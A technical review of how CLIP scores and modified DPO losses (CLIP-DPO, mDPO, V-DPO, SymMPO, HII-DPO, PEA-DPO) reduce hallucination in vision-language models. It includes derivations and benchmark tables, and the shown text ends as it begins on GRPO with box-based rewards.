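CLIP can score how well a text matches an image, and it costs far less to run than a large VLM or GPT-4V. *CLIP-DPO* (Ouali, Bulat et al., 2024) uses these scores to rank answers, producing 750,000 preference pairs without human labels or paid models. What a VLM can learn from the pairs depends on what a CLIP score measures.

### How CLIP scores a text

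CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each produces one vector, $v$ for the image and $t$ for the text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,y) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

Researchers often multiply it by 100, so a cosine of 0.28 becomes a score of 28.

OpenAI trained both encoders on hundreds of millions of captioned images. For image $i$ in a batch of $B$ images, the loss is

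$$-\log \frac{\exp(s(I_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s(I_i,y_j)/\tau)},$$

and a matching term does the same for each caption. Training therefore pushes the score of the true caption above the scores of captions that belong to other images. The temperature $\tau$ typically ends up near 0.01, which makes small differences count. A caption with a score of 30 gets about 7.4 times the probability of one with a score of 28.

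Scores are close together in practice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a median score of 30.3 for 22,000 genuine captions and 29.4 for altered copies of them.

### From images to preference pairs

Ouali and colleagues started with 2.9 million images from the SFT data of MobileVLM-v2, a family of small, efficient VLMs. MobileVLM-v2 models described each image in response to five prompts, to vary the captions. A version of Mistral 7B, a text-only language model, then used the captions to write two questions per image, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. CLIP scored the captions and questions against the image, and a series of filters removed the unsuitable ones.

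| Filter | Reason |
|---|---|
| Keep only a sample of images that mainly show text | CLIP scores these highest, so a fixed cutoff would favour them |
| Drop long captions | CLIP learned mostly from short texts |
| Drop captions that score under 28 | They match the image poorly |
| Drop questions that score under 25 | They are generic, and the captions already cover them |
| Drop questions whose correct answer scores low | Mistral never saw the image and may be wrong |
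| Pair two captions only if their scores differ by more than 2 | A smaller gap is weak evidence that one is better |
| Pair only captions of similar length | The model might otherwise learn to prefer a length |

For each image, CLIP-DPO kept the caption pair with the widest score gap among those that passed. The higher-scoring caption became the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. This left about 700,000 caption pairs and 50,000 question pairs. Each VLM then trained on them for one epoch of ordinary DPO.

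One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a market. Mistral's first question asks for the central focus of the image, which would suit almost any photograph. Its CLIP score is 15.0, so the filter drops it. The second question, which asks what type of market the image shows, scores 26.7 and passes. Simple text rules then join this question to its correct answer, producing the caption "type of market is depicted in the image a fruit and vegetable market". The caption scores 29.1, so the question enters the training set with both its correct and wrong answers. CLIP ranks captions against each other, but it only filters question pairs, because it never scores the wrong answer.

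Some caption pairs correct a clear mistake. In one, the chosen caption describes a man in an orange shirt kicking a ball, while the rejected one describes a group of people kicking it. Others are less clear. One chosen caption mentions an Apple computer and a laptop on a desk, while the rejected one mentions a laptop and a desktop computer. Both captions may be accurate, in which case the pair trains the model to name the brand.

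Ouali and colleagues describe the captions as self-generated. That fits MobileVLM-v2 but not LLaVA-1.5-7B, which they also trained on these pairs even though another model generated the captions.

### The pilot test

Before building the dataset, the team checked whether CLIP could catch errors that a VLM misses. They had GPT-4 write three false versions of each of 1,000 detailed captions, which added an object, changed an attribute or changed a relation. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the false caption a higher probability than the original in 61 cases for added objects, 76 for attributes and 119 for relations. In these cases, CLIP scored the original higher 83% of the time for added objects and at least 59% of the time for each of the other types.

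The result for added objects is encouraging, but 59% is hard to distinguish from chance with only 76 or 119 captions. The test also leaves out the roughly 900 captions of each type that LLaVA had ranked correctly. CLIP may have ranked some of those wrongly, which would make it a less useful judge than these percentages suggest.

### Results on AMBER

The main evaluation used AMBER, whose hallucination and coverage rates were introduced above. For *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 1,004 images and had annotators list every visible object. A program extracts the nouns from a model's description and keeps those that appear in any of the benchmark's object lists. CHAIR is the share of these objects that are absent from the image. If a description names ten listed objects and one isn't in the image, its CHAIR is 10% and the whole description counts as hallucinated. The program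 misses invented objects that are on none of the lists, and it doesn't check colours or positions.

AMBER also asks yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and whether two things touch. It computes precision and recall for the answer "no", and combines them into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. The overall score averages the two halves of the test:

$$\text{AMBER score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - \text{CHAIR} + \text{F1}).$$

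For LLaVA-1.5-7B this is (100 − 7.8 + 74.7)/2, or 83.5.

| Model | CHAIR | Coverage | Hallucination rate | Yes/no accuracy | F1 | AMBER score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 72.0 | 74.7 | 83.5 |
| with HA-DPO | 7.2 | 33.6 | 19.7 | 68.3 | 80.5 | 86.7 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 3.7 | 47.8 | 16.6 | 77.8 | 82.9 | 89.6 |
| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 81.4 |
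| with CLIP-DPO | 4.2 | 38.9 | 10.8 | 71.2 | 74.9 | 85.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 | 38.7 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.7 | 41.5 | 13.1 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 87.8 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 | 38.9 | 10.4 | 71.9 | 74.1 | 84.9 |
| with CLIP-DPO | 4.0 | 38.0 | 10.1 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4V | 4.6 | 67.1 | 30.7 | 83.4 | 87.4 | 91.4 |

CLIP-DPO raised LLaVA's score by 6.1 points, about two thirds of which came from the yes-or-no questions. (The paper's text gives the gain as 7.8, which doesn't match its table.) HA-DPO, which trains on GPT-4's corrections, raised the score by 3.2 points.

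Both methods raised LLaVA's F1, but HA-DPO did so by making the model answer "no" more often. After HA-DPO, LLaVA answers "no" to 98.4% of the questions where "no" is correct, but about a third of its "no" answers are wrong, and its accuracy is lower than before training. CLIP-DPO raised accuracy by 5.8 points, so LLaVA got better at telling true statements from false ones.

For the MobileVLM-v2 models, almost all of the improvement comes from the yes-or-no questions. Their descriptions barely changed, and the hallucination rate rose from 8.9% to 10.8% for the 1.7B model and from 11.1% to 13.1% for the 3B model. Only LLaVA's descriptions became much more accurate, possibly because it was learning from shorter, more cautious captions than its own. MobileVLM-v2 mentions fewer objects and invents fewer. After training, LLaVA also mentioned and invented fewer than before, and its coverage fell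 from 51.0% to 47.8%. Ouali and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Naming what is in the picture

The classification results are better evidence that the model uses the image. Each model described the main object in photographs from nine datasets of cars, pets, flowers and other subjects. SigLIP's text encoder then matched each description to the nearest class name. SigLIP is a CLIP-type model, but not the one that ranked the captions.

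LLaVA's accuracy rose from 34.0% to 44.8% on pet breeds and from 7.3% to 16.3% on flowers. Its average over all nine datasets rose from 41.5% to 47.3%. (The paper gives the starting average as 40.0%, but its nine figures average 41.5%.) MobileVLM-v2 7B improved more, from 41.6% to 54.5%. HA-DPO changed LLaVA's results very little.

A model can't guess a dog's breed from the wording of the prompt, so it must be getting the breed from the image. The vision encoder stayed frozen, so the features were available before training and the language model learned to put them into words. Part of the gain may come from the model saying "beagle" where it used to say "dog", since CLIP tends to score specific names higher, though the specific name still has to be right.

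Some other abilities declined. On TextVQA, MobileVLM-v2 1.7B fell from 52.1% to 47.8% and LLaVA from 58.2% to 56.4%. LLaVA also lost 2.7 points on GQA, and its average over six general benchmarks fell from 68.8 to 67.9. The averages for the two larger MobileVLM-v2 models stayed about the same or rose slightly.

### Which scorer and which loss

Ouali and colleagues repeated the training of MobileVLM-v2 1.7B with four different scorers. Its AMBER score before training was 81.4.

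| Scorer | AMBER score | Average classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 79.8 | 42.3 |
| SigLIP-L/16 | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| ViT-H/14, trained on LAION-2B | 84.3 | 44.2 |
| ViT-H/14, trained on DFN-5B (used in the main results) | 85.3 | 43.7 |

When the original CLIP ranked the answers, the model scored lower on AMBER than it had before DPO. Ouali and colleagues conclude that a powerful scorer matters. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because SigLIP-L/16 is also a "large" model and did nearly as well as the biggest scorer. Another possibility is that the original CLIP is too similar to MobileVLM-v2's vision encoder, also a CLIP ViT-L/14, and gives high scores to answers that repeat the encoder's mistakes. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows such a shared mistake. Given a photograph without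 a bed, CLIP assigned a probability of 82% to the statement that it contained a bed and 18% to the statement that it contained a bird. LLaVA, which uses a CLIP encoder, also reported a bed.

The choice of loss mattered less. The alternatives to DPO (IPO, KTO and SLiC) scored between 83.2 and 83.6 on AMBER. DPO scored 85.3 with $\beta = 0.1$ but only 83.3 with $\beta = 0.3$, so its small lead may come from tuning. CLIP-DPO didn't test the filters separately, so it is unclear which ones the results depend on.

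### What a CLIP score cannot judge

CLIP is trained only to distinguish an image's caption from the captions of other images in the batch. If a photograph shows a dog under a table, few other captions will mention a dog and a table, so detecting the two objects is usually enough. CLIP therefore gets little practice in telling "under" from "on". *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) uses similar reasoning to explain why relations are harder for such models than attributes. A batch may well contain a brown dog and a white dog, but it will rarely contain the same two objects in two different relations.

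Tests confirm the weakness. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022), CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations, which is about chance, and 61% on verbs. Winoground tests models on pairs of images whose captions use the same words in a different order. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-type models do only slightly better than chance on it, and also lists negation and counting as unreliable. For the car park question, a CLIP judge could probably reject an answer about bicycles, but it would be poor at choosing between an answer of three red cars and an answer of four.

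Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested an error much closer to hallucination. They started from a short correct phrase, such as "a dog", and added one plausible but false detail. The addition should lower the score, but CLIP scored the correct phrase higher in only 34.0% of cases. The figure was 40.2% when the false detail was an object or attribute and 27.8% when it was a relation.

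This seems to contradict the pilot test, in which CLIP rejected 83% of added objects. The pilot used full captions, where one more object changes the text only slightly, while Kargi and colleagues used bare phrases. Adding almost anything to a bare phrase makes it look more like the captions CLIP was trained on. CLIP-DPO's rule that paired captions must have similar lengths should remove some of these cases, but it can't help when both captions are equally long and one includes a plausible invented detail.

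Long answers are also a problem because CLIP reads at most 77 tokens. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* used captions averaging 150 words, and in 43% of its pairs the altered words came after the cutoff, so CLIP gave both captions in the pair the same score. Extending the limit doesn't fully solve this. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) tested Long-CLIP, a version built for longer text, and found that adding the accurate details in the rest of the caption to the opening summary sentence lowered the average similarity from 0.320 to 0.308.

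CLIP scores are even less useful for ranking written reasoning. CLIP compares a text with the image without using the question, and it compresses the whole text into one vector. A wrong subtraction in the third step of a geometry solution hardly changes that vector, and most of the steps describe nothing visible. *MMaDA* (2025), which trains a multimodal model with a variant of GRPO, uses a CLIP reward for captions but checks the final answer for geometry problems.

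### Image-text similarity as a training signal since 2022

Researchers had used CLIP scores as a reward before DPO existed. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) trained a captioning model to raise the CLIP score of its captions instead of their similarity to human ones. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also trained on CLIP scores, using PPO. It warned that a policy may learn to produce incoherent text that scores well, so it added a reward for text to which a language model assigns high probability. CLIP-DPO is less exposed to this problem because its pairs are fixed and training involves no search for high-scoring text.

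Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, brought the score closer to the model's own errors. LLaVA-1.5 writes several candidates for each sentence of an answer, and each candidate $s$ receives

$$R(s) = \lambda\,R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\,R_T(s),$$

where $R_I$ is the CLIP score out of 100 and $R_T$ is the probability that LLaVA gives the sentence. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become a DPO pair, and the process runs for three rounds on about 13,000 images. Scoring single sentences keeps the text short enough for CLIP, and the pairs are on-policy. On the formula as printed, CLIP has most of the influence unless $\lambda$ is tiny, because a sentence of 15 tokens at 0.7 each has an $R_T$ of only 0.005.

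The share of the 7B model's descriptions that mentioned an invented object fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. A version without CLIP reached 24.0%, so CLIP contributed little of that reduction. It contributed more for the 13B model, where the rate fell from 48.3% to 37.0% without CLIP and to 28.0% with it.

Later results cast doubt on two of CLIP-DPO's selection rules. For each image, the method keeps the caption pair with the widest CLIP gap. Qiu and colleagues split BPO, an existing preference dataset, into quarters by CLIP gap and ran DPO on each. The quarter with the widest gaps helped least on Object HalBench, lowering the hallucination rate from 54.7% to 52.7%, while the narrowest quarter lowered it to 41.3%. The narrowest quarter includes any pairs that CLIP ranks the wrong way round, which CLIP-DPO would have discarded or reversed. However, the AMBER rates of the four quarters differed by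 less than two points, and the data came from a different source than CLIP-DPO's.

The other rule is the minimum score for captions. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found no benefit from selecting captions by score for a reward model. Accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of reward models, was 68.5% with the highest-scoring quarter of captions, 67.8% with the lowest-scoring quarter and 69.8% with a random quarter.

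Recent work tends to retrain CLIP or combine it with other signals. Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned it on single objects and relations paired with false versions. This raised its accuracy on their test from 34.0% to 76.4% but lowered its average accuracy on ordinary image classification from 63.6% to 59.9%. *SPECS* (2025) retrains the score for long captions so that wrong details lower it. In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a CLIP model on phrases that LLaVA-1.5-7B had labelled as grounded or hallucinated, then used the CLIP model to steer the same LLaVA model during generation. This lowered the AMBER hallucination rate to 20.1% with coverage of 48.2%, close to CLIP-DPO's figures, without changing LLaVA's parameters. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) includes a PPO baseline for captioning that combines the CLIP score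 with a judge's check of individual claims and similarity to reference captions.

CLIP-DPO's result for LLaVA-1.5-7B is still respectable, but methods with smaller datasets and more careful judging have done better. OPA-DPO's hallucination rate was five points lower at almost the same coverage, with less than a hundredth of the data. Lim and colleagues' figures give AVES-DPO an AMBER score of 91.8, compared with 89.6 for CLIP-DPO. AVES-DPO also has higher yes-or-no accuracy, at 82.3%, but lower coverage. OPA-DPO and AVES-DPO judge separate sentences or claims, whereas CLIP-DPO gives each caption a single score. CLIP-DPO is still much cheaper per pair, since it needs neither GPT-4V nor a large VLM as a checker.

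## Why DPO can ignore the image, and losses that correct this

Wang and colleagues, who developed mDPO, tested whether DPO learns anything from the images in its training data. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small VLM, on 10,000 GPT-4V judgements from the Silkie dataset, with and without the images. On MMHal-Bench, the 96-question hallucination test, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. Scores from ordinary DPO also didn't improve steadily as the number of pairs grew.

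Both models could see the images during the test, so neither was answering blindly. But the training images had contributed nothing that this benchmark could detect. (A later section describes the same test for GRPO.)

### How wording alone can satisfy the loss

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split the policy's preference for the chosen answer into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{image}}.$$

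The wording part is the preference the policy would have without the image. The image part measures how much more the image raises the probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss depends only on their total. If training raises the total by 5 and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, however the 5 is divided between the two parts.

Suppose the rejected descriptions in a dataset often end with an invented sentence about people in the background. The policy can separate most of these pairs by making such sentences less likely for every image. That one change works for thousands of pairs, whereas checking for people requires the policy to use the content of each photograph, so it will probably learn the change in wording first.

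Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *V-DPO*, measured how much of the learned preference comes from wording. They compared the log-probabilities that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives to accurate and hallucinated answers, first with the image and then with the image features set to zero. DPO widened the gap by 18.5 with the image and by 7.6 without it, so about 40% of the learned preference remained when the image was removed.

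DPO can also teach a model to trust images less. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DPO on 1,834 pairs, in which the chosen answer was factually correct and the rejected answer was supported by a misleading image. After training, the model followed misleading images less often, but when the text came after the image, it favoured the text even more strongly than before.

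### The three parts of the mDPO loss

Let $r(I,y) = \beta \log\,[\pi_\theta(y \mid I,q)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,q)]$ be the reward that DPO implicitly assigns to an answer. mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(r(I,y_w) - r(I,y_l)\big)}_{\text{DPO}}\; \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(r(I,y_w) - r(I',y_w)\big)}_{\text{image contrast}}\; \underbrace{-\log\sigma\big(r(I,y_w) - \delta\big)}_{\text{anchor}}.$$

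The image-contrast term keeps the chosen answer fixed and compares the true image $I$ with a damaged copy $I'$, by default a random crop of less than 20% of the original. The policy can't lower this term by favoring the answer's wording regardless of the image. If training makes the answer 7.4 times as likely with either image, both log-ratios are +2, their difference is zero, and the term stays at 0.69. If the log-ratios are +2 for the true image and −3 for the crop, the term falls to 0.47. To lower the term, the policy has to make the answer depend on the image more than it does in the reference model.

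The anchor deals with the weakness noted earlier, that the DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Wang and colleagues found that this often happens in practice. Here are two cases with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the default anchor value:

| Log-ratio of chosen answer | Log-ratio of rejected answer | DPO term | Anchor term |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | −3 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.47 | 0.80 |

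In the second case the chosen answer has only about a seventh of its original probability, but the DPO term is the same. The anchor term is higher, which pushes the probability back up, though the probability can still fall if the other terms outweigh the anchor. The anchor is also necessary for the image-contrast term, because the policy can satisfy that term by making the answer unlikely for both images and especially unlikely for the crop.

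### What mDPO improved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny and LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same 10,000 pairs with each loss.

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 0.58 | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 0.56 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 0.42 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
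| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 0.57 | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 0.65 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 0.54 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Some of Bunny's improvement comes from including less in its answers, as its coverage fell by eight points. LLaVA's coverage rose slightly, but less than with DPO. Human experts also compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench and judged mDPO's answer to be as good as or better than DPO's for 89% of the questions.

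Half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from the 12 questions that contain a false premise about the image. Bunny scored 0.83 on these before training, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. This gain is encouraging because only the image can show that the premise is false, but 12 questions of one type are a narrow basis for a general claim. On questions about attributes, Bunny's score fell from 3.92 before training to 3.08 with mDPO.

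The two added terms work much better together. Bunny scored 2.36 with only the anchor added to DPO, 2.50 with only the image contrast, and 2.96 with both. Later experiments also support the anchor. In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) removed parts of their loss one at a time, and removing the anchor lowered the average over five benchmarks the most, from 63.4 to 61.2.

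*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO and mDPO on a different set of 21,400 examples, with less one-sided results. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 56.5% to 12.9%, while mDPO cut it to 19.9%. On AMBER's yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy was 71.8% before training. DPO left it almost unchanged at 71.3%, while mDPO raised it to 80.6%. One explanation is that a model can learn to write safer descriptions from text alone, but needs the image to tell whether a particular statement is true. Liu and colleagues instead attribute DPO's lead on descriptions to noise in the captions they used to build the pairs.

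### A gap in the derivation

The image-contrast term looks like DPO but doesn't follow from the same derivation. In ordinary DPO, the normalising term $Z(I,q)$ cancels because both answers share an image. When the images differ, the difference between the rewards is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I',q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I',q)} + \beta\log\frac{Z(I,q)}{Z(I',q)}.$$

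mDPO leaves out the last term, which amounts to an unknown offset that differs from one training example to the next.

SymMPO, by Liu and colleagues, avoids this problem. It matches each image $I$ with a similar one, $I'$, and obtains a correct answer for each, $y$ and $y'$. In the loss, $y$ is the preferred answer and $y'$ the rejected one for $I$, and the roles are swapped for $I'$. Each comparison involves a single image, so $Z$ cancels.

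This design also removes the shortcut of learning from wording alone. Suppose the policy learns to favour $y$ by a margin of 0.5 whatever the image. The loss is then 0.47 for the first photograph and 0.97 for the second, a total of 1.45, which is higher than the 1.39 at the start of training. On the same data as before, SymMPO scored 2.89 on MMHal-Bench, compared with 2.71 for mDPO and 2.44 for DPO. SymMPO also includes an ordinary DPO term, an anchor and a term that keeps the two margins similar, so the symmetric pairs don't account for all of the improvement.

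It is unclear how much the missing offset matters. Deng and colleagues found that contrasting two images scored lower on average than contrasting two answers, by 1.97 points when an image generator made the second image and by 0.56 points when the second image was a careful edit of the first. But the two versions also learn from different comparisons, which could explain the difference even if $Z$ plays no role. Their own method, IC-VCO, puts both images in one prompt and tells the model which one to answer about, so the inputs match exactly. With edited images, it beat the best competing loss by 1.24 points on one 7-billion-parameter model and by 0.48 points on another.

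### V-DPO

V-DPO changes the objective from which DPO derives. To the reward and the KL penalty it adds a bonus for answering differently with the image than without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid I,q)\big) + \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big).$$

The resulting loss subtracts $\alpha/\beta$ times the image's contribution, $\log\,[\pi_\theta(y \mid I,q)/\pi_\theta(y \mid q)]$, from each log-ratio. V-DPO treats the subtracted amount as a constant when it computes the update, so the subtraction changes only the update weight. If the chosen answer's log-ratio is 5 higher than the rejected answer's, its image contribution is 4 higher, and $\alpha/\beta = 0.25$, then the adjusted difference is 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the update weight rises from 0.38 to 0.40. Training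 therefore continues slightly longer on pairs where the image supports the chosen answer.

Xie and colleagues also built 5,000 preference pairs around unusual scenes. In one example, they took a photograph of a couple cutting a cake. A language model suggested replacing the cake with a pile of rocks, and an image generator made the edit. If the question is what the couple are cutting, its wording favours "a cake", so the support for "a pile of rocks" has to come from the image.

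The synthetic pairs seem to have mattered more than V-DPO's new term. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading prior knowledge, training on these pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 48.2% to 55.5% with ordinary DPO and to 55.3% with V-DPO. Training on human corrections from RLHF-V raised it to 51.3% with DPO and 51.6% with V-DPO. On AMBER, the synthetic pairs gave a lower hallucination rate with V-DPO (30.8%) than with DPO (33.6%), but the human corrections gave 27.3% with both losses.

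### HII-DPO

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses images that contradict the model's expectations, but selects those that fool a particular model. An object detector locates an object in a photograph and software masks it, and both steps are repeated until the detector no longer finds the object. The model then describes the edited photograph ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the missing object, the photograph counts as a hallucination-inducing image. Typical examples are a bathroom without its sink and a railway without its train.

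The model writes several possible next sentences for a description of such an image, and the detector checks each one. The chosen and rejected sentences follow the same opening text, but the rejected one mentions an object that the detector can't find. Training uses the ordinary DPO loss, with all four probabilities conditioned on the edited image. This works against the shortcut because the rejected sentence is the more natural one for the scene. But Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can learn either to rely more on the image or to mention sinks less often in bathrooms, whatever the image shows.

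They tested several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, including SENTINEL, an earlier method that also applies DPO to single sentences. The masked-object column gives the share of descriptions that mention the missing object, across about 800 separate edited images.

| Method | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER hallucination | Masked object mentioned | TextVQA accuracy | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
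| Before training | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% | 58.2% | 66.8% |
| mDPO | 30.7% | 27.5% | 53.2% | 47.3% | 67.3% |
| HII-DPO | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 58.2% | 68.6% |
| SENTINEL | 5.5% | 14.6% | 38.8% | 58.2% | 69.2% |
| SENTINEL with image contrast | 1.5% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 57.5% | 67.9% |

A model that mentions fewer objects will do better on the masked-object test, since the object is always absent. HII-DPO's stable TextVQA score suggests that the model hasn't lost its ability to read images. Selecting images that fool the model also helps. With this selection, the model mentioned the missing object in 18.8% of descriptions, compared with 37.2% when Yang and colleagues masked objects at random. The method also lowered the rate for a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 47.0% to 17.4%, although that model's score on MM-Vet, a test of combined abilities, fell from 72.0 to 69.8.

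The last row of the table reports results from using the edited photographs as rejected images in an mDPO-style contrast. This version has the lowest hallucination rates but scores about a point lower on each general test. Yang and colleagues think the contrast penalizes true statements. If the chosen answer describes a woman, a stove and a sink, and the rejected image lacks only the sink, the loss lowers the probability of the whole answer for that image, including the correct statements about the woman and the stove. This could make the model more reluctant to describe anything. It may also contribute to mDPO's 11-point drop on TextVQA, but mDPO's published recipe uses three passes over the data and a learning rate five times as high as HII-DPO's, so the loss function may not be the main cause.

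### Choosing the rejected image

A good rejected image makes the chosen answer false while changing little else. If it differs too much from the original image, the policy can tell them apart without using the details. If the chosen answer is still true of the rejected image, the loss penalises a correct answer.

Results from mDPO fit this rule. Using an unrelated photograph as the rejected image left Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench at 40.7%, compared with 27.0% for small crops and 33.7% for crops of 20% to 50%. Feng and colleagues choose more carefully. They make 30 copies of each image, mask a random 9% of each copy, and keep the one that CLIP rates least similar to the original, on the assumption that it has lost the most important content. They compared this with simpler choices on LLaVA-1.5-7B:

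| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 9% masked, selected with CLIP | 3.03 | 10.3% |
| Entirely black | 2.90 | 12.3% |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 11.3% |
| 30% of blocks masked at random | 2.64 | 14.1% |
| Rotated by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 12.5% |

PEA-DPO scored 2.81 on MMHal-Bench with no image contrast, higher than it did with crops, random blocks or rotations. Rotation scored lowest, probably because a rotated photograph still shows everything the answer mentions. The best images added only a modest gain, so most of PEA-DPO's improvement comes from its answer pairs and other changes to the loss. The method's coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 46.7%.

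Deng and colleagues edited single details in images, such as an object's colour, and rewrote the answer to match. The edits were much closer to the originals than fully generated images were, with average CLIP similarities of 94.7 and 72.9. Replacing generated images with edits raised scores for all six losses they tested on both models, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. For one model, ordinary DPO with edited data averaged 66.1, close to mDPO's 66.2, so better data can provide much of the benefit of a special loss. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) takes another approach, using several rejected images for each answer.

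### Description and reasoning

These losses have improved reasoning much less than they have reduced hallucination. Liu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions covering six abilities. The model scored 33.3 before training, 33.4 with DPO, 34.2 with mDPO and 34.8 with SymMPO. Removing the anchor from SymMPO raised the score to 36.2 but made hallucination worse. PEA-DPO raised the same model's accuracy on AI2D, a test on science diagrams, from 49.1% to 51.9%, but lowered it on MMMU, a set of university-level problems, from 35.3% to 33.4%.

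An image contrast gives a coarse training signal for reasoning. If a crop hides one label in a geometry diagram, a ten-step solution becomes less justified as a whole, but most of its algebra is still valid. The loss lowers the probability of the entire solution without identifying the step that depended on the label.

Work on reasoning has focused on the answer pairs instead. *VisualDeltas* (2026) creates pairs by having a model answer the same question about an image at different resolutions, so the difference between the answers comes from what the model could see. *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025) separates the part of an answer that describes the image from the part that reasons about it, and adjusts the training strength for each. *S2H-DPO* (2026) reports that DPO produces better reasoning across several images than SFT on the chosen answers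 alone, without reducing single-image ability.

Whether DPO helps can depend on how the preference pairs are judged. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) scored answers against a checklist written for each image and question. Selecting DPO pairs with these checklists raised the average over a set of public benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7, whereas selecting them by outcome alone lowered it to 75.8.

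## GRPO with rewards computed from boxes and labels

Unlike the preference pairs in the last three sections, verifiable rewards don't need a judge. Computer-vision datasets can supply them because annotators have already drawn a box around each object in a photograph and labelled the object.

Researchers used such rewards long before VLMs. *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) trained an agent to find an object by moving and reshaping a box in steps. The agent received a reward when a step increased the box's intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, and a penalty when a step reduced it. A VLM writes the corner coordinates of its box as text, so IoU can score its answer too.

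This reward is hard to earn without using the image, because few questions reveal where an object is. If a red car fills 5% of a photograph, a policy that always draws a box around the whole picture gets an IoU of 0.05, and no reward if the rule ignores overlaps below 0.5. Box rewards therefore give the policy a stronger incentive to use the image than most rewards for short text answers do. How the rule combines several boxes into one number also affects what the policy learns.

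### Visual-RFT's detection reward

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, applied GRPO to Qwen2-VL, the predecessor of Qwen2.5-VL. For detection, the model lists a box for every object of a named category, with a confidence from 0 to 1 for each. The reward has three parts:

$$R = R_{\mathrm{IoU}} + R_{\mathrm{conf}} + R_{\mathrm{format}}.$$

The program matches the predicted boxes to the true ones and sets the IoU of any unmatched box to zero. $R_{\mathrm{IoU}}$ is the mean IoU of the predicted boxes. $R_{\mathrm{conf}}$ is the mean of a score that equals the confidence $c$ for a matched box and $1-c$ for an unmatched one. $R_{\mathrm{format}}$ is the usual format bonus.

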